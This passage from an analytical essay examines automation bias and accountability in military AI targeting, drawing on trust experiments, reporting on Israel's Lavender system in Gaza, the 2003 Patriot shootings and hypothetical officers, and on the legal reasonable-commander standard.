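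A game provides better evidence that people knowingly override their own judgment. In Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), *Trust and reliance on AI*, players saw a partner's past choices, judged whether the partner would cooperate, and then decided whether to cooperate themselves. In the fourth of six rounds, some received advice to cooperate. Jovchevski and colleagues report that, among players who had just judged their partner very likely not to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% did with advice labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice from an expert had no significant effect. The label didn't show how often the advice was right, so the players who followed the AI seem to have trusted it without a reason, though more than half of those it advised kept to their own judgment.

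### Soldiers and the public

In the experiments closest to targeting, people identified aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received an answer from an AI or a human analyst and could change their own. The answer they received was right or wrong at random.

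People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after its advice about 20% of the time. This rose to 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. The pattern fits the researchers' theory that people with a little familiarity are overconfident in AI and learn its limits as they gain more, though changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, since some of the advice was right. Participants also seemed to require less testing of the AI than of a human analyst. They followed the analyst most often when told that both had been tested extensively, but preferred the AI when told that both were still in testing.

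*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using the same task. On the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to work out the answer, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. The cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch for a source described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing, while the description made almost no difference in the comparison group.

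The cadets' trust therefore depended partly on a relevant reason. Their training may explain this, but the two groups took the survey three years apart, and answering a questionnaire for course credit is different from identifying aircraft in a war. The study also measured only commission errors, so it can't show whether a cadet would notice a problem that the AI had missed, which Skitka's students did badly.

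### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender is software that the Israeli military used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. In *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine, Abraham (2024) cited unnamed intelligence officers who said the software gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. According to The Washington Post, a person's score could rise if they shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changed their phone number.

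In Abraham's account, staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand early in the war and judged about 90% correct. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them or asking why the software had picked someone. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. An officer called B., quoted by Common Dreams, said he had "zero added value as a human" except as a stamp of approval.

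Kozlovski (2024), in *When Algorithms Decide Who is a Target*, calculates that if one in ten of the 37,000 people Lavender marked was marked wrongly, there were about 3,700 errors, though not everyone marked was attacked. The sample was probably large enough to estimate the average accuracy. If it contained 300 names, for instance, and 270 were correct, the true rate would plausibly be between 86% and 93%. But confirming that someone belongs to Hamas doesn't establish who is holding his phone on a given night. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a suspect had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. Checking that the target was male would not have caught any of these mistakes.

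The Israeli military (IDF) denies the central claims. In a statement last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a database that connects existing intelligence on members of armed groups, and says a person's inclusion can't be the sole basis for an attack. According to the IDF, an analyst must identify the target, an intelligence officer must approve the identification, and a commander decides whether to strike, with a separate assessment of civilian harm each time. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF also denied using any AI system that tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist.

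The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, and its account falls between the two. Vetting a recommendation could take from three minutes to five hours. At the start of the war, the army reduced the number of human sources it required to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one. A soldier said that some poorly trained colleagues attacked people without any confirmation, and another person said that at times the only requirement was that the target was male. Kahn and colleagues cite this investigation when they conclude that the early reports of approvals in seconds were likely incorrect. The investigation suggests that 20-second approvals were not universal, but it also supports the claim that some approvals involved almost no checking.

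Much of the conflict could arise because the military mostly describes what its procedures require, while the sources describe what some units did in the first weeks. That can't explain all of it, because three people told the Post that Lavender scored how likely someone was to be a militant, which is hard to reconcile with the military's denial that any system tried to predict this.

If the sources are right, the officers had some reason to trust Lavender, because someone had checked a sample. But they had no limit on that trust, since sources told Abraham that they had to treat its output almost as an order. They were also hardly prepared to withdraw their trust. One source said that "mistakes were treated statistically", so finding a mistake gave nobody a reason to treat the next name differently. An officer can therefore abdicate his judgment even when he has some reason to trust the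 system, if he would approve anything it recommended.

By contrast, the commanders who authorised the lists knew the estimated error rate and accepted it. The Post also cites the Israeli organisation Breaking the Silence, which reported from soldiers' testimonies that the army accepted about 15 civilian deaths for one low-level Hamas member. A former legal adviser said the ratio in 2014 was one civilian for a high-level militant. People made these choices, not software, and if the reports are accurate, they used their judgment and may have committed a grave wrong. Calling this abdication would make them sound more passive than they were.

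### The Patriot shootings

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Patriot's software had mistaken the aircraft for enemy missiles. The crews could veto an engagement but were unwilling to overrule what they considered the quicker and better judgment of a computer, according to French and Lindsay, who cite the military writer Peter Singer. Jovchevski and colleagues add that the crews had noticed incorrect displays, so they had evidence that the system was unreliable.

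It looks like a clear case of strong automation bias, but if the object on the screen was a missile, vetoing the shot could have killed the crews and the people they were protecting. Even an officer who thought an alert was more likely wrong than right might have let the system fire. But that reasoning assumes the officer has only seconds to decide, and the faulty displays had appeared earlier. Whoever was in charge could have taken the battery out of its automatic setting, or required a second source for every identification, while there was time to think. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. If the crews and their superiors were going to withdraw their trust, they needed to do it when they saw the faults, because by the time of the alert a veto had become very dangerous.

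### Fifteen seconds and forty minutes

In a hypothetical case, a major approves strikes on rocket launchers in open desert and spends about 15 seconds on each. Last month, patrols visited 500 sites the targeting system had nominated and found launchers at 485, or 97%. She checks that the picture is less than ten minutes old, that the location is inside the tested area, and that no building or civilian vehicle is within the blast radius. If any check fails, she passes the nomination to a colleague who has more time.

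Her unit also has a stop rule. Each day it picks 20 nominations at random and sends a drone for a close look. If three or more are wrong, everyone stops relying on the system's identifications until testers find the cause. If the system is still right 97% of the time, this will happen by chance about one day in 50. If its error rate rises to 20%, the rule has a 79% chance of stopping it on the first day and a 96% chance within two. The rule stopped it last week, after an update made the software mark water tankers as launchers, and for two days the major identified trucks herself.

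A captain in another unit spends forty minutes on each building the system nominates. He reads every reason it gives, enlarges every picture and writes a page of notes. But everything he reviews comes from the system, and he doesn't know how often it is wrong. When he can't decide, he reasons that the army wouldn't have given him bad software, and approves the target. Suppose only 60 of the 100 buildings nominated to him this month are rocket stores. He approves 58 of those and 37 of the other 40. After he has spent 67 hours on reviews, 61% of the buildings he approved are rocket stores, compared with 60% of those nominated.

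The major can explain why she trusts the system, where that trust ends, and what made her withdraw it last week. She still makes the judgment about bystanders herself, though in empty desert it rarely takes long. The captain is more diligent, but in the cases he finds hard he relies on the system with no evidence that it is reliable. On the working definition, he abdicates in those cases despite his diligence, and the major does not. If he approved only what he could establish from the pictures himself, he wouldn't be deferring and wouldn't need the error rate. The army never told him that rate, and it deserves much of the blame.

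Approval time still matters as evidence. Nobody can find out in 20 seconds whether a man has lent his phone to his brother, so a logged time of 20 seconds shows that the officer didn't check, while one of 40 minutes shows only that he had time to. A minimum approval time would have slowed the major down and made no difference to the captain.

### When a superior sets the pace

An officer who needs five minutes to check a nomination properly can check 12 an hour. If her colonel requires 60 approvals an hour, she has to approve the other 48 unchecked. This is not automation bias, because she has no time to look. Jovchevski and colleagues apply this reasoning to Lavender. If its operators had no time to verify targets, they attribute the resulting deaths to "wrongful use or malicious misuse" of the system. Kahn and colleagues likewise attribute the problem to senior leaders when procedures require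 soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

A fast pace doesn't by itself show that the colonel has abdicated. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler distinguishes delegating execution from surrendering judgment. A commander who authorises attacks on defined types of target within defined limits has made his decision in advance and remains responsible for what follows, just as a ship's captain is responsible for a collision that happens while she is asleep. The colonel would be delegating execution if he had studied the system's record, concluded that nominations in open desert need only 15 seconds, and put that in an order under his own name.

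The colonel abdicates if he sets the pace at 60 nominations because headquarters wants a higher total, and he assumes that the officers will catch any mistakes. The officers may assume that someone has cleared the system for that pace. Nobody then makes the check that each approval depends on. The officer can't create more time, but she can report that she is checking only 12 of the 60 nominations, and she can refuse to record the others as verified. If she does neither, she helps hide from the colonel that he needs to make a decision.

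Leaders may also present a choice of pace as a necessity. Kozlovski recounts that in a 2021 book, the head of the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit called people a "bottleneck" and complained that no number of them could produce enough targets per day in wartime. But someone has to decide how many targets are enough. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the army's target centre. If 100 of them were on duty at any time and did nothing else, they could have spent an hour on each of Lavender's 37,000 suspects in just over two weeks. It would have taken much longer in practice, because they also had thousands of buildings to vet, but careful review still seems to have been possible at a slower rate of attack.

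Telling officers that they are accountable may not be enough to make them check. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried this with professional pilots in a later simulator study, and it had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway. When the researchers asked pilots to explain their decisions, some remembered seeing cues that had not been there. An officer who sincerely testifies that she saw crates in the picture may also be wrong, so an investigator should compare her account with a record of what was on her screen.

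### What a reasonable commander would have known

The law judges a commander by the information reasonably available before the attack. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried the German general Lothar Rendulic for laying waste to northern Norway, which he had done because he expected a Soviet advance that never came. It acquitted him on that charge because the danger could honestly have seemed real to him at the time. In 2003 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set a more demanding test for harm to civilians in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić. The test, which lawyers call the reasonable commander standard, is whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive casualties.

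The IDF appeals to the same principle when it states that commanders assess proportionality from what they know before a strike, not from its results. This is correct as a statement of law, but it doesn't answer Abraham's main charge. If the army had measured an error rate of 10% before it adopted the lists, it could foresee that about one name in ten would be wrong.

What information is reasonably available depends on the commander and how much time she has. The officer at the edge of the town doesn't have twenty minutes to wait for a drone pass, but the trial results are available to her if they have been in a folder on her desk since last month. Declining to open the folder doesn't make the standard easier to meet, because a reasonable commander would have opened it. Armies can, however, keep information from their own commanders. According to the Post, Israeli intelligence reports to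 senior commanders omitted whether a finding came from an algorithm or from human sources. A commander who read such a report might have acted reasonably on the information he had, and the question would then be whether the people who designed the report acted reasonably.

The standard also doesn't test whether someone has abdicated. Suppose an officer approves a strike without looking at her screen, though everything on it would have convinced a careful colleague that the building was a rocket store. A court that asked only whether a reasonable commander could have ordered the attack might find nothing wrong with it. She would still have failed in her own duty to verify the target, and nobody would have judged whether the people inside could be killed. The major in the desert, by contrast, may one day approve a strike on what turns out to be a water tanker, with sound reasons and after making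 every check, and neither break the law nor abdicate.

### The charge against refusing reliable advice

Filler argues that ignoring the system altogether for fear of abdicating can also be a moral failure, because a commander who uses a less discriminating human process when a more precise system is available accepts avoidable deaths for the sake of his own moral comfort. French and Lindsay summarise the roboticist Ron Arkin's related case for machines, which is that fear and rage can lead people in combat to commit war crimes.

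Deferring to the system could save many lives. In the earlier example, an officer who relied on her own reading would wrongly approve attacks on 30% of shops, compared with 5% if she followed the system. She could hardly justify the additional errors to a shopkeeper's family by saying that she preferred to use her own judgment.

People do refuse good advice. Kahn and colleagues report that West Point cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of trials and the public in 45%, far more often than either group followed wrong advice. These figures are probably too high. The researchers say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the cadets' figure is based on 516 trials, and 236 cadets playing five easy rounds each, with AI advice in 44% of them, would produce about 519. If the count included all of those rounds, cadets who started with the right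 answer and kept it when the AI agreed would have been counted as rejecting its advice.

In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Writers have used the disaster as a warning both against trusting computers and against ignoring them, because they disagree about what happened. In French and Lindsay's account, the ship's Aegis system misidentified the airliner as a fighter and nobody on the command crew disagreed. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified it correctly and the crew rejected the identification.

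Filler's charge depends on evidence that the system is more precise. He describes the better system as "less proven", and a commander who has seen no proof can't know that refusing it will lead to more deaths. Filler himself holds that a commander may not use a system whose behaviour he can't reliably predict in the current conditions. The charge is also weaker against an officer who declines to strike than against one who strikes on her own judgment. An officer who holds fire because she doubts the system's nomination of a building may leave people exposed to rockets, but she doesn't kill anyone by mistake. If she instead bombs a building that the system classifies as a shop, because it looks to her like a rocket store, she has ignored a warning that could have saved the people inside.

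An officer who does this hasn't abdicated under the working definition, because she didn't act on the system's output. But she has relied on her own eye much as the captain relied on his software, without asking how often it is right, which pictures it tends to get wrong, or what would make her stop trusting it. If she had compared her past readings with the later findings at each site, she might have learned that she mistakes three shops in ten for rocket stores.
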